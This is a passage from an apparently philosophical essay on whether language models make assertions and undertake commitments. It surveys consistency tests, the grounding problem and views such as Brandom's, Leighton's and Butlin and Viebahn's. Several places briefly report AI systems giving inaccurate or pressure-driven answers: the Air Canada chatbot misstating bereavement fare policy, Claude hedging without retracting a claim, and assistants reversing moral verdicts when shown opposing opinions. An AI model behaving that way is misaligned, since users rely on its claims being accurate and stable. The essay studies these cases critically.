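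The models' answers were often inconsistent. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that something is true, but a feeling makes her believe it is false. For example, a glass walkway has passed its inspections but still frightens her. Most of the Qwen, Gemma and Claude models predicted that she would say the walkway wasn't safe, and that she wouldn't utter the paradoxical sentence. Yet when told that she had uttered it, they answered that she might well be in this situation. With reasoning on, models accepted 27 to 58% of the situations that their own answers about Robin had ruled out, depending on the model family.

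Qwen and Claude named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as something assertion requires of speakers. This is plausible, but a model could know a famous example and also have the underlying skill. The pre-1931 model talkie could help distinguish knowledge of the example from the skill, because its corpus ends before Moore described the paradox. Researchers could compare the probability its base version assigns to a puzzled reply, such as "What can you mean?", when Robin asserts the sentence and when she reads it aloud.

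### One answer from Claude

In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad (2026) applied Brandom's account to a single exchange. He asked Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Claude replied that adults should generally be free to choose, and that AI companions give lonely people "genuine comfort" but also carry real risks. It concluded that governments should regulate the companions rather than ban them.

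Muhammad's first request for Claude to reconsider used more loaded terms, including "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Claude accepted that these were serious problems but kept its conclusion, noting that governments regulate social media rather than ban it. Muhammad objects that if companies manipulate lonely people, Claude's appeal to free choice needs revising, and Claude didn't revise it.

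Muhammad then told Claude to suppose that long-term studies showed the companions increased social withdrawal and worsened mental health. Claude acknowledged "significant tension" with its earlier claims and said that a ban would become easier to defend. But it kept to phrases like "if the data showed" and never said that its claim about comfort had been wrong. Muhammad concludes that Claude stayed coherent and could describe retracting a claim, but did not clearly retract one itself.

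The wording of the prompt may explain part of this. People asked to suppose something usually answer with "would", and someone who hadn't seen the studies might sensibly hedge. A better test would be to give Claude an actual report and return to the subject several turns later, as in probe 9. If Claude then recommended AI companions as a comfort to lonely people without mentioning the report, it would not have withdrawn the claim in any useful sense. Muhammad's conversation illustrates how to look for commitments, but one exchange with one post-trained model can't show how models generally behave.

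### How far a commitment reaches

Muhammad treats Claude's three replies as coming from one speaker, since people deal with a chatbot as a single conversation partner. Arkoudas and Batzoglou compare answers to separate tasks. A mismatch between those answers breaks a commitment only if a model's commitments extend beyond one exchange, so researchers have to decide whether a claim is binding within one conversation, for a character, or for every copy of a model.

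For a base model, it makes sense to test whether each character stands by what that character has said. If character A calls a bridge safe and character B calls it unsafe, the model has written both sentences, but neither character has contradicted himself. The model may also have A withdraw the claim in one continuation and defend it in another, just as a novelist may draft two endings. The model makes a mistake if, for no reason, A denies something A said earlier in the same text.

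The models Huang and Zhang tested typically gave both verdicts on a few dozen of the 240 moral stories when asked repeatedly in separate requests. If a claim bound every copy of a model, these models would have contradicted themselves before anyone objected. This counts against holding a model to its claims across conversations, even though an assistant seems to keep the same character from one to the next.

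Within a conversation, by contrast, a model's earlier answer does influence its later ones. Huang and Zhang's models changed their moral verdicts far less often than they would have if each new answer had ignored the previous one. But in many cases, giving reasons for a verdict protected it against pushback only slightly better than an equally long claim to have thought carefully, with no argument.

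Results for one model can't safely be applied to another with the same origin either. Huang and Cai compared two assistants built from the same Llama base model. On the peanut story, an opposing opinion raised one assistant's chance of reversing its verdict from 12% to 94%, and the other's from 49% to 60%. The claims one assistant would drop were a poor predictor of which claims the other would drop.

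I think the right scope for a consistency test depends on who relies on the claim. If two clerks at a bank quote different interest rates, neither has contradicted herself, but customers can fairly expect the bank to resolve the difference. People who get conflicting answers about the bridge from separate copies of a chatbot have a similar complaint, whether or not the model is the party that should answer it. Consistency across copies is therefore a reasonable standard for a product. But to find out what pre-training has taught a model about commitment, we only need to test whether each character in a text stays bound by what that character has said.

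### Human lapses and lasting memory

People are inconsistent too. They forget what they said and revise their views without admitting it, and many would have hedged as Claude did. They also give way to pressure. When the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people in the 1950s to judge the lengths of lines, they went along with a group's obviously wrong answer about a third of the time, but few would conclude from this that they lacked the norms of assertion.

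Muhammad replies that human lapses happen within a practice that can repair them. If somebody reminds A next week that she called the bridge safe, she can accept that this conflicts with what she says now and hold herself to the correction from then on. He sees nothing comparable in Claude, because readers supply most of the continuity between its answers.

Lasting memory would change part of this. If a chatbot's software stores notes on past conversations and adds them to new ones, last week's claim can influence today's answer just as an earlier turn in the same conversation would. Researchers could then run probes 7 and 9 a month later. But memory also creates new ways for the chatbot to fail. The notes may include the claim that the bridge is safe but omit its withdrawal. And if each user has separate notes, the chatbot could keep telling the council that the bridge is safe while telling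 a newspaper that it isn't, which we would not accept from an engineer.

Storing a claim is also different from being bound by it. Leighton's test confronts a system with its own earlier reasoning. It would show this difference more clearly with a control that attributes the same reasoning to a colleague, because a speaker can disagree with a colleague without having to retract anything. If the model responds the same way in both cases, it is treating its own past claims only as information.

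## Does a model that makes the right moves take part in the practice?

Suppose a base model passes every test described so far. In the dialogues it writes, speaker A gives up the claim about the bridge only for good objections, and speaker B asks for reasons only when A has given none. Developers then turn the model into an assistant that behaves just as well in its own conversations. A county engineer asks it about a real bridge, and it replies that the bridge is safe because it passed its inspection in March. Has anyone made a claim?

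Philosophers who agree about everything the assistant writes could still disagree about whether it takes part in the practice. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing understanding a sentence with taking on a commitment by producing it, when a system might do one without the other.

### Understanding without sentience

Brandom distinguishes sentience from sapience. As Sambrotta explains, sentience is the conscious awareness an animal has as it finds its way around, which is more than a thermostat's reaction to heat. Sapience is the ability to grasp and use concepts, which get their content from their inferential connections with each other. Every sapient creature we know of is also sentient, so it is natural to suppose that sapience requires sentience.

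Ryan Simonelli rejects this in *Sapience without Sentience* (2026). The abstract on PhilPeople equates having a concept with mastering the inferential role of an expression, and suggests that training on linguistic data is in principle enough for that. On this account, someone has the concept "safe" if they know what follows from calling a bridge safe, what would support that claim and what would rule it out. The county engineer's assistant knows all this, so on this account it understands what it wrote, whether or not it feels anything.

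The argument works only if text contains the whole of a word's role. Simonelli (2025), in *How to be a hyper-inferentialist*, distinguishes rules that connect sentences with other sentences from rules that also connect perceptions with sentences, or sentences with actions. A hyper-inferentialist explains meaning using only the first kind. If those rules aren't enough, a model trained only on text is missing part of the meaning of "crack", and the dispute is then about grounding.

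Even if the assistant has the concepts, it may not have made a claim. The woman who learned the rules of the Commons from transcripts understood what it was to withdraw a remark, but she had no remarks to withdraw until she won a seat. Simonelli could accept this, because his argument is about understanding.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further in their book *Going Whole Hog*. They start with everyday observations, such as that a chatbot answered a question or made a suggestion. They then reason that anything that answers questions knows things, anything that knows things has beliefs, and anything that acts has intentions. They conclude that the best models are full linguistic and cognitive agents.

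Critics will say that the first step begs the question, because they doubt that the chatbot answered anything. Cappelen and Dever reply that people who say "it answered my question" are neither pretending nor using a metaphor, and that we shouldn't overrule them just because the system predicts tokens. That is a good reply to anyone who commits the redescription fallacy. But everyday talk is poor evidence about whether a system has made a commitment. People also say that the satnav told them to turn left, but if the road is closed, nobody thinks the satnav has to defend or withdraw anything.

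*How LLMs Might Think* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Models can play chess, write code and produce soufflé recipes, but even if some of these capacities require inference, the model as a whole may not make inferences. Similarly, a driver's visual system works out how far away a lorry is, but the driver herself doesn't infer the distance. She just sees that the lorry is close.

The paper distinguishes inference from association by what can change it. Only certain non-rational interventions can change an association. A man who associates bridges with falling may still feel dread after reading a report that a bridge is safe, and may need fifty uneventful crossings to get over it. But he should give up an inference when he learns that one of its premises is false. Any new text can change a language model's next output, whether it is a reason or an insult, so a change alone is little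 evidence of inference. The assistant passes a stricter version of the test because it changes its answer in response to good objections but not bad ones in the same tone.

### Learners and rumours

In *Chatting with Bots* (2024), Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne found weighty arguments both for and against the view that chatbots make assertions, and they drew on child development to propose a category between full assertion and none. Children go through a stage of what Williams and Bayne call proto-assertion before they can fully assert anything, and chatbots might count as proto-asserters too.

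Sambrotta rejects the comparison because he thinks models, unlike young children, have no sensitivity at all to norms of inference. That view would be hard to defend in the case of the county engineer's assistant, whose answers still follow the reasons when the wording changes.

Another problem is that we treat a child's early words as almost-claims partly because we expect her to answer for such remarks in a few years. The father who tells his daughter that the stove is hot corrects her partly so that she will learn to do this. Nobody expects this of an assistant, which its developers will probably replace next year. Williams and Bayne could answer that what a speaker is doing today can't depend on what she will do later. Even if the girl never learned to say more than she does now, she would still have told her father that the stove was cold.

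In *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"*, Belshaw reports that the philosopher Pete Wolfendale thinks models are in the game of giving and asking for reasons without being players. Wolfendale compares their outputs to rumours. A rumour that a bridge is unsafe has definite content. People can draw conclusions from it, check it, or dismiss it because of an inspection in March, even if they never find anyone who vouches for it.

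The comparison with rumour fits a base model's output well. It fits the assistant less well, because the engineer can ask the assistant for its reasons, which nobody can do with a rumour. Wolfendale's defenders might reply that those reasons are further rumours. Each can be true or false and can support the one before, but they might say that nobody vouches for any of them.

Leighton makes a similar point by calling a model's outputs "commitment-apt". People can challenge them and reason from them as commitments in a discussion, but the model has not committed itself to anything. He thinks the model lacks four capacities.

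- **Ownership** is recognising what one says as one's own commitment, which limits what one may say next.
- **Reflexive acknowledgement** is understanding, when somebody corrects one, that one had committed oneself to something the evidence rules out.
- **Justification** is giving reasons while understanding that they serve as one's own defence.
- **Accountability** is bearing the consequences of what one says, and being someone whom others can sensibly trust, blame or resent.

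As evidence that models lack the capacity for justification, Leighton points out that they give contradictory justifications in different contexts without noticing the tension. Actual models do this, but the imagined assistant doesn't. It also passes his test for ownership if it treats its earlier reasoning as binding and defends, revises or retracts it. He could then deny that it owns its reasoning only on the ground that it lacks an inner awareness of itself as the speaker, even though that awareness would make no difference to anything it says. He considers such awareness essential, but it is unclear why someone needs it to be committed to a claim.

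### Words that nobody means

Other philosophers deny that there is a speaker at all, and many of them appeal to intentions. According to Paul Grice's 1957 analysis, a man who shouts "Fire!" in a theatre means something by it because he intends the audience to believe there is a fire, to recognise that intention, and to believe him partly because they recognise it. If a nervous tic makes him shout it, he hasn't meant anything, even if everyone runs for the exit.

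Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye reach a stronger conclusion in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* (2025). They argue that a model's outputs have no literal meaning because the model lacks the intentions that meaning requires. They deny that a model could borrow its meanings by deferring to human speakers, or that relations among its concepts could determine them. They still accept that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from the outputs.

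Leighton replies that intentions are only one way for words to get meaning. Someone may scribble "It's raining" on a scrap of paper with no thought of a reader, and a passer-by who finds it can still sensibly take an umbrella. Maps and diagrams have no intentions, but they can be right or wrong. These are good examples of content without a communicative intention, but none of them has a speaker. If the note is wrong, the passer-by can't complain that its writer misled her.

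In *Large Language Models, Agency, and Why Speech Acts Are Beyond Them (For Now)* (2024), Reto Gubelmann argues that using language is acting, and that only autonomous organisms have the intentions that action requires. He sees a language model as a mechanism whose purposes come from outside it. The title includes "for now" because he thinks the design of these models is a small step towards autonomy.

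Companies are an awkward case for Gubelmann. An airline has no metabolism, but it makes promises, and people hold it to them. He could say that airlines make promises only through their employees, who are organisms. That seems right, but then a non-organism can hold a commitment if organisms are suitably involved, and people are involved with chatbots in many ways.

Sambrotta calls a model's outputs "degenerate speech acts". He starts from J. L. Austin's observation that saying something can fail to count as doing it. In one of Austin's examples, a man with no authority to name a new ship smashes the bottle on its bow and announces a name. He says the right words, but he doesn't name the ship. Sambrotta thinks that a chatbot's statements likewise have the form of assertions, but that nobody takes on the commitments that give an assertion its force.

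The comparison helps explain how the assistant could write a flawless sentence without making a claim. But the man at the shipyard lacked the shipowner's authorization to name the ship, and nobody has to authorize people to make claims about bridges. A stranger may make one, just as an engineer may, and we then ask whether the stranger can back it up. Sambrotta says that the assistant lacks normative standing, which in his view comes from being answerable, so he still has to show that the assistant isn't answerable.

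### Talking to a prop

Another explanation is that we are playing a game of make-believe. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023), Fintan Mallory accepts that chatbots' outputs are literally meaningless but holds that they are meaningful within the game. He relies on the philosopher Kendall Walton's idea of prop-oriented make-believe, in which people pretend in order to convey something about the prop. For example, when we say that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, we pretend that Italy is a boot to convey the town's real location. Mallory thinks that we similarly learn about the world by treating a chatbot's output as if somebody were telling us something.

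Mallory's account explains how people can gain knowledge from something that isn't a speaker. It is less convincing as a description of users, most of whom don't think they are pretending. Mallory can reply that people often rely on make-believe without noticing, as when they say the sun is trying to come out.

The assistant also behaves unlike most props. Italy's coastline doesn't change when someone objects that the country looks more like a leg. But if the engineer objects that there is a crack in the girder, the assistant considers the objection and changes its answer for a good reason. It actually does much of what we were supposed to be pretending it does, though we still have to pretend that somebody is answerable for the answer.

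### Must a speaker be answerable?

In *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, Poibeau explains why answerability matters even to people with no interest in speech acts. A model might refer to the right bridge and still produce false or unstable statements about it. He therefore moves the discussion from reference to assertion, commitment and accountability.

Brandom explained the connection in his 1983 paper *Asserting*. Someone who makes a claim authorises others to repeat it and takes responsibility for justifying it if challenged. For example, a county engineer might rely on a colleague's word when she tells a council meeting that a bridge is safe. If a councillor asks why she believes that, she can refer him to the colleague. Without this arrangement, everyone would have to verify everything personally. A parrot that squawks "safe" doesn't take part in it, because the parrot couldn't justify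 the claim if she referred the councillor to it.

A speaker can be answerable in two senses. In the first, it is up to her to give a reason for her claim or withdraw it. In the second, others may blame or punish her if she does neither. The assistant comes close to being answerable in the first sense. If the engineer refers the councillor to it, the councillor can ask about the inspection, mention the crack, and get either a good defence or a retraction. People hesitate to call it answerable in the second sense because it is hard to see what blaming it would achieve.

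Leighton requires more than either of these, since he thinks a responsible speaker must recognise the commitment as hers. Brandom's account of undertaking a commitment does not start from that recognition. In *Making It Explicit*, he recalls that in the eighteenth century a man enlisted by accepting the queen's shilling from an army recruiter. Some recruits thought a stranger in a tavern was just being generous, but they were committed anyway because of what accepting the coin entitled others to expect from them.

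In the same way, A never thought about lorries but became committed to the claim that the lorry could cross. Recognition may still matter, though. If the recruiter had slipped his shilling into a scarecrow's pocket, the army would not have gained a soldier. The recruit, unlike a scarecrow, could find out what he had done and then march or knowingly desert. Leighton can say that the assistant is more like the scarecrow. The best reply is that a scarecrow can't carry out a soldier's duty to march, but the assistant can do what making a claim requires, which is to defend the claim or withdraw it.

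### Who could sanction a model, and how?

In *AI Assertion* (2023), Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that an entity can assert only if its outputs have a descriptive function, meaning that they serve to indicate how things are, and the agents it interacts with can sanction it. They argue that the second condition is necessary because assertion is a social practice governed by norms.

Butlin and Viebahn argue that a base model's outputs do not have the function of describing the world, because pre-training rewards likely text whether or not it is true. Further training for correctness may give the outputs this function. But Butlin and Viebahn think even models with this training fail the second requirement, because their users can't sanction them. Sambrotta finds both requirements reasonable but insufficient, because he thinks a speaker must also respond to inferential norms as norms.

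Developers have the most power over a model, since they can retrain it, restrict it or withdraw it from use. But changing a model's weights because it made false claims is more like operating on a liar's brain than calling him a liar. The operation may stop the lies, but it doesn't treat him as someone who ought to have known better. A user who clicks a thumbs-down button is even further from sanctioning the assistant, because the click becomes one item in a dataset that might influence a later model.

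But sanctions can be mild. Brandom says in *Making It Explicit* that a community can punish a breach either by beating the offender with sticks or by taking away a permission, such as admission to a festival. The villagers punish the boy who cried wolf by no longer taking his word.

People can impose this penalty on an assistant. Suppose the engineer catches it in a false claim and says she won't accept its word about any bridge again without seeing the certificate. Over the next hour, the assistant produces a certificate each time it calls a bridge safe, but still gives its opinion of her draft letters without one. Later it asks whether it has regained her trust about footbridges. It has registered a loss of standing on one subject and changed its conduct accordingly.

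A faulty thermometer also loses credit, but nobody would call that a sanction, because the thermometer can't do anything to regain it. When people have good grounds to discount what a speaker says, she can offer a reason, submit to a check or concede the point, and so regain entitlement. The assistant can do the same, but only within a conversation, unless its software keeps a record. If it starts every morning with full credit, the engineer's penalty has almost no effect.

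Whether this satisfies Butlin and Viebahn depends on whether the target of a sanction has to mind it. If so, we would need to know whether the assistant minds anything, and we could not learn that by testing its reasoning. If a sanction is a change of standing that the target can respond to, an assistant with a lasting memory could qualify.

A base model couldn't qualify as a participant either way. It may complete the fable of the boy who cried wolf correctly, with the villagers staying indoors on the third night, and so show that it has learned how people penalise false alarms. But nobody has penalised the model itself, and when it starts a new document, there is no earlier speaker who could have lost credibility.

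### Whose claim is it?

A claim that a model produces may be somebody else's. A lawyer who reads out a client's statement makes the client's claim, not her own. Philosophers call this proxy assertion, and Philip Nickel argued in 2013 that artificial speech can work in a similar way.

In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the lower bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and it refused to refund the difference. When Moffatt took the dispute to a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay him.

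Proxy assertion describes this case well. The airline sets its own fares and had put the chatbot on its website to tell customers about them. If a county offers an assistant that reports which of its bridges are open, the county makes a claim each time the assistant answers. A user who has a model draft a letter and then signs it also makes the claims in the letter.

Sambrotta objects that in ordinary use there may be no such principal. The engineer asked a general-purpose assistant about a bridge its developers have never heard of, and they didn't authorise it to speak for them about bridges. If every answer were the developers' claim, they would contradict themselves many times a day, whenever two users got conflicting answers. The engineer can't have made the claim either, since she was asking.

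Leighton divides responsibility among developers, who choose the data and disclose the limitations, deployers, who decide where a model is suitable, and users, who decide how far to rely on it. He recommends that people treat a model's outputs in high-stakes settings as suggestions that need checking. This division is sensible, but it doesn't follow that the commitments themselves belong to the human actors, as he also says. A company that sells a faulty thermometer may have to pay compensation when a parent misses a fever, even though it never claimed that the child was well.

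So somebody can be responsible for the harm a false output causes without having asserted its content. In the engineer's case, either the assistant made the claim or there is a claim that nobody made. Wolfendale's comparison with rumours allows for the second possibility.

### Is being treated as committed enough?

On Brandom's account, commitments exist because people treat each other as having them. This might seem to imply that the assistant has commitments once enough people treat it as having them. If so, the dispute would be easy to settle, since millions of people already ask chatbots to justify themselves.

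Brandom's account is more demanding. In *Making It Explicit*, he separates being committed from being taken to be committed, because scorekeepers make mistakes. He also distinguishes a system that others interpret as having commitments from a community whose members attribute commitments to each other. The system's commitments derive from its interpreters. In his later work on Hegel, he argues that standing depends on mutual recognition, using the example of a good chess player. Nobody can become one by deciding to be, and praise from people who can't play doesn't help. A player is good if the players she considers good also consider her good.

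A participant must therefore keep score of other people's commitments as well as have its own scored. An assistant that only answered questions could be scored by everyone without keeping score itself. The imagined assistant also asks the engineer how she knows, notices when she contradicts herself, and stops relying on claims she can no longer defend. If attributing commitments to people consists in treating them in these ways, the assistant attributes commitments to the engineer.

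Enzo Fenoglio argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that a model that makes the right moves still does not take part in the practice. In every exchange between a person and a model, he says, only the person enforces correctness, only people are accountable, and an output has practical standing only if people take it up. An output that nobody reads has no standing, and one that somebody reads and rejects has standing only as a discarded move. He applies the same rule to an experiment in which conventions emerged among interacting models. In his view, these conventions are stable patterns that become norms only if people take them up.

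Fenoglio argues that no capability could alter these conditions. Under his "positional" criterion, someone has a commitment only if they stand within a practice where others can challenge and sanction them, and where they bear the consequences of losing entitlement. Behaviour can't establish that someone has this position, just as perfectly imitating an officer's conduct doesn't make someone an officer.

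Fenoglio is right that behaviour alone can't give a model a position in the practice, but for the same reason a model's behaviour can't show that it could never have one. Suppose an apprentice points out the crack and everyone at the meeting ignores her. Most of us would say that her objection counted and that the others were wrong to ignore it, so it didn't need their response in order to count. Fenoglio could reply that she already had a position in the practice because people had admitted her. But he leaves open whether future institutions could admit an artificial system. On that view, the barrier is institutional and could be removed without any change in the model.

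Brandom's own discussion of artificial intelligence, in *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), is old and no more decisive. He asked whether the abilities needed to use language could be broken down algorithmically into simpler abilities that something without language could have. He doubted it, mainly because of how people revise their beliefs. Any new fact might bear on anything a person believes, so she has to know what to ignore.

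Brandom's example, borrowed from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, is the property of being a "fridgeon". Every particle in the universe is a fridgeon whenever Fodor's refrigerator is switched on. When the refrigerator switches off, every particle loses that property, but this gives no one a reason to revise their beliefs about bridges, for example. Brandom suspected that only language users could tell which of the endless properties like this were worth ignoring. If so, nobody could build the ability to use language out of simpler abilities.

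The example of the girder and the toll booth window is a small test of the same skill. Language models have done well enough on such tests that the 2008 doubt looks less serious than it did, although nobody achieved this by writing out the decomposition Brandom had in mind. He contrasted that approach with training, which can take a pupil from simple abilities to complex ones even if nobody knows how to break the complex ones down. Pre-training is training in this sense. But in the training he described, a teacher responds to what the pupil does, and in pre-training nobody treats the model as having said anything.

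The table sets out what each view requires. The third column is about pre-training alone, before anyone has made an assistant of the model.

| View | What it requires | Could pre-training supply it? | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simonelli: sapience without sentience | Mastery of inferential roles | Yes, in principle | Inferences that follow wording and tone instead of content |
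| Cappelen and Dever: full cognitive agents | Conduct that we correctly describe as answering, suggesting and so on | In part; a base model often continues a question instead of answering it | A good reason to think that such descriptions are loose talk |
| Williams and Bayne: proto-assertion | Some features of assertion, as in a young child | Perhaps the skills, but a base model has no role of its own in a conversation | Finding that the likeness to children is superficial |
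| Wolfendale: in the game, not playing | Outputs that people can assess and reason from | Yes | Somebody, or something, that vouches for the outputs |
| Leighton: participation without responsibility | Uptake, repair and correction to participate; the four capacities to be responsible | Some of the first group; none of the second | A system that treats its past claims as its own in every context |
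| Butlin and Viebahn: no assertion yet | A descriptive function, and sanctions from those it deals with | No | Training for truth, together with penalties that affect the system |
| *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*: no literal meaning | The right kind of intentions | No | Evidence of such intentions, or a theory of meaning that does without them |
| Gubelmann: no speech acts for now | Action by an autonomous being | No | A system that sets and maintains its own purposes |
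| Mallory: make-believe | For real meaning, communicative intentions or following linguistic conventions | No | Evidence that a model has such intentions or follows conventions |
| Sambrotta: degenerate speech acts | Response to inferential norms as norms, learned by being held answerable | No | Systems that undertake commitments and that people hold to account |
| *Asymmetric Communication*: humans alone keep score | A position in a practice of mutual assessment | No; nor could any other training | Institutions that gave a system that position |
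| Nickel: proxy assertion | A person or organisation that the system speaks for | No; this comes from how people deploy the system | A principal who authorises the system to speak on the subject |

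## How linguistic competence differs from grounded understanding

The county engineer's assistant can identify what follows from "there is a crack in the main girder", what would support it and what it rules out. But the base model behind the assistant learned the word "crack" from text alone. Some philosophers conclude that when the assistant writes the word, it lacks grounding, the connection between words and the things they are about, and so isn't about cracks. If they are right, a model could handle every inference about bridges correctly even though none of its sentences were about bridges.

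### A dictionary, a room and an octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese might try to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. If she looks up the word for "bridge", she finds only more characters she can't read, and looking those up doesn't connect any of them to an actual bridge. Harnad asked how a system that only manipulates symbols could escape this circle. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, Cojocariu (2026) argues that nobody has solved the problem for language models, and that even describing an internal state as "carrying information about cats" connects it only to a description of cats rather than to cats.

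Harnad drew on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Searle, who reads no Chinese, sits in a room with rule books that tell him which characters to send out in reply to those that come in. His replies are so good that people outside think he understands Chinese, but he doesn't understand a word.

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller proposed a thought experiment about language models. Two people are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers one islander in the other's place. It manages small talk, but then a bear attacks the islander, who asks how to fight it off with some sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus would fail here, because it knows only the form of the language and has never connected the word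 "stick" with sticks.

In *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, Gubelmann (2024) doubts that failing to give useful advice about the bear would show that the octopus doesn't understand meaning. Most people couldn't give useful advice about fighting bears either, but they know what "stick" means. The octopus might also just need more text. If it tapped a second cable, between two experts who talked only about fending off bears with sticks, it could eventually give good advice without having touched a stick.

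Chatbots can now give advice about bears, so the octopus argument was wrong as a prediction about what models can write. It can still be made in Searle's form, as the claim that the octopus could give perfect advice without knowing what the advice was about. No test of the advice could refute this claim, so we have to ask what grounding requires.

### Four requirements

The table lists four things that philosophers have thought a word needs in order to be about something.

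| Requirement | What "crack" would need | Could text-only pre-training meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal contact | A causal chain from cracks to the model's use of the word | Yes, if the chain can run through the people who wrote the corpus |
| Perception and action | Someone who applies the word to cracks they perceive, and acts on it | No |
| Communicative intention | A speaker who means cracks by it | Probably not |
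| A function acquired by selection | An internal state that training preserved because it tracks cracks | Doubtful, since training rewards tracking what people write about cracks |

### Inheriting reference from the corpus

We can refer to Aristotle even though we never met him. According to the philosopher Saul Kripke, this is because a chain of speakers connects our use of the name to the people who named him. We don't need to know much about Aristotle, and may even be wrong about most of what we believe about him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen extended this account to language models in 2024, as Millière and Buckner describe. People who could refer to Aristotle wrote the text that models are trained on, so a model's words may refer to him too, if the model belongs to the linguistic community in the right way. Leighton compares this with children who learn the word "electron" from a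 textbook.

Kripke also required that people who learn a name intend to use it for the same thing as the people they learned it from. A woman who names her dog Aristotle doesn't refer to the philosopher when she calls the dog. It is unclear whether a model can have such intentions. As Millière and Buckner report, Steffen Koch argues that a model's design can replace the intention, because developers build models to continue existing patterns of use. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement and argues that mechanical repetition can pass on reference.

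Neither answer fully explains how a model can name things that nobody has named before, such as parts of a picture it has just drawn with keyboard characters. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who raised this problem, suggest that we may be justified in attributing intentions to a model if those intentions best explain its behaviour.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that meaning requires intentions. In one of their examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for an animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge that she said something false, because she meant the animal. They argue that if a model has no intentions, nothing determines which kind of bat its sentence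 is about.

The surrounding text doesn't always make clear whom a pronoun refers to. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," "she" and "her" could each refer to either woman. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the argument to all words. "Boot" can mean part of a car in Britain but not in Canada, and they think a speaker's intention determines which variety of English she is using.

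They accept that a speaker can sometimes borrow a meaning. If Sita overhears the sentence about the bat and repeats it without knowing which kind of bat it refers to, her report means whatever the first speaker meant. But a base model has no first speaker to defer to, since it learned the word "bat" from both zoologists and cricketers.

Something inside a model may still determine which reading of an ambiguous sentence applies. After writing "A bat is stuck in the window", a model may next mention wings or a handle. Suppose one of its internal states already makes wings more likely, and changing that state makes the model write about a handle instead. The state then does part of what Sita's intention does, because it selects one reading and shapes what follows. It would not be an intention in Grice's sense, since the model need not want anyone to recognise it. But the argument from ambiguity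 requires only something that selects a reading, and researchers can look for that in a base model.

### Meaning as conceptual role

In 2022 Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued that words can have meaning without referring to anything. As Millière and Buckner recount, their examples included "justice", which nobody can point to, and "perpetual motion machine", which describes nothing that exists. Piantadosi and Hill hold that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts. Text is good evidence of these roles because people use their concepts when they write.

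This looks like the inferentialist view that the meaning of "crack" lies in what supports applying the word and what follows from applying it. But inferentialists need not conclude that the models understand the word. The philosopher Ned Block, who developed an influential theory of conceptual roles, thought that these roles also connect what we sense to what we do. Text-only models lack both the sensing and the acting.

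Brandom's account also includes perception and action. He builds on Sellars, who distinguished moves within language from moves into and out of it. A person who sees a crack and says "there's a crack" moves from perception into language. If she concludes that she should close the road, and then closes it, she moves from language into action.

In *Towards a Computational Account of Inferentialist Meaning*, Piwek models Brandom's practice of giving and asking for reasons as a game that a computer could play. Players can assert, challenge, retract, make an observation or perform an action. A text-only model can write assertions, challenges and retractions, but it can't look at a girder for cracks or lower a barrier. If knowing the meaning of "crack" includes knowing how to make all five moves, pre-training on text teaches at most part of it. Only someone who explains meaning entirely by relations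 between sentences, as Simonelli's hyper-inferentialist does, can ignore observation and action.

How much it matters that a text-only model can't perceive or act depends on whether every speaker has to be able to. A blind engineer can't report a crack by sight, but she knows what cracks do to bridges and can rely on her colleagues' reports. A text-only model could be in a similar position if other members of the community observe the world for it. But the engineer still perceives and acts in other ways, while the model does neither. The arrangement also requires some speakers who can perceive, because a community consisting entirely of text-only models could never find out whether a bridge was cracked.

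Perception wouldn't be enough either. Piwek follows Sellars in holding that an observation report has no meaning apart from its inferential connections with other sentences. A camera that prints "crack" when a crack is in view has at most one of the abilities needed to use the word.

### What a model's vectors track

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière restate Harnad's problem for neural networks. Language models work on vectors, which are lists of numbers, so Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what makes a vector about anything. They answer in terms of the vector's function.

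Millière and Buckner use the example of a frog to explain why function matters. Suppose one of the frog's neural states responds to flies, but occasionally also to bees. If the state represented whatever caused it, it would represent flies-or-bees and could never be mistaken. To make sense of a mistake, we need to know what the state is supposed to respond to, which we can learn from its history of selection. If evolution preserved the state because it helped frogs catch flies, responding to a bee is an error.

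Training also selects internal states. Suppose a base model has a state that responds to text about cracked girders. Pre-training may have preserved it because it tracks cracks, or because it tracks reports of cracks. Cracks and reports of them usually occur together, but not when a newspaper falsely reports a crack. The model then lowers its loss by predicting the rest of the report, even though the girder is intact. This suggests that the state's function is to track what people write. In general, next-token prediction doesn't seem to be the right kind of task to give internal states the function of tracking the world.

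Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that post-training can supply the missing function. When developers train a model to give answers that people judge accurate, they select internal states partly because those states help the model represent the world accurately. On this view, a text-only model can become grounded without a camera or body, and a model trained on images might not. But grounding would then come mostly from post-training, which works on states that pre-training supplies.

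Pre-training could be enough for grounded understanding in a few domains. Othello-GPT was trained on game records, and the moves in a record fully determine the position on the board, so an internal state that tracks the record also tracks the position. But no amount of text about a bridge determines whether one of its girders is cracked. Human ratings don't entirely solve this problem, because a rater who has never seen the bridge can judge an answer only by what she has read. Training selects more clearly for tracking the world when the reward depends on what actually happens, such as whether a program runs or crashes.

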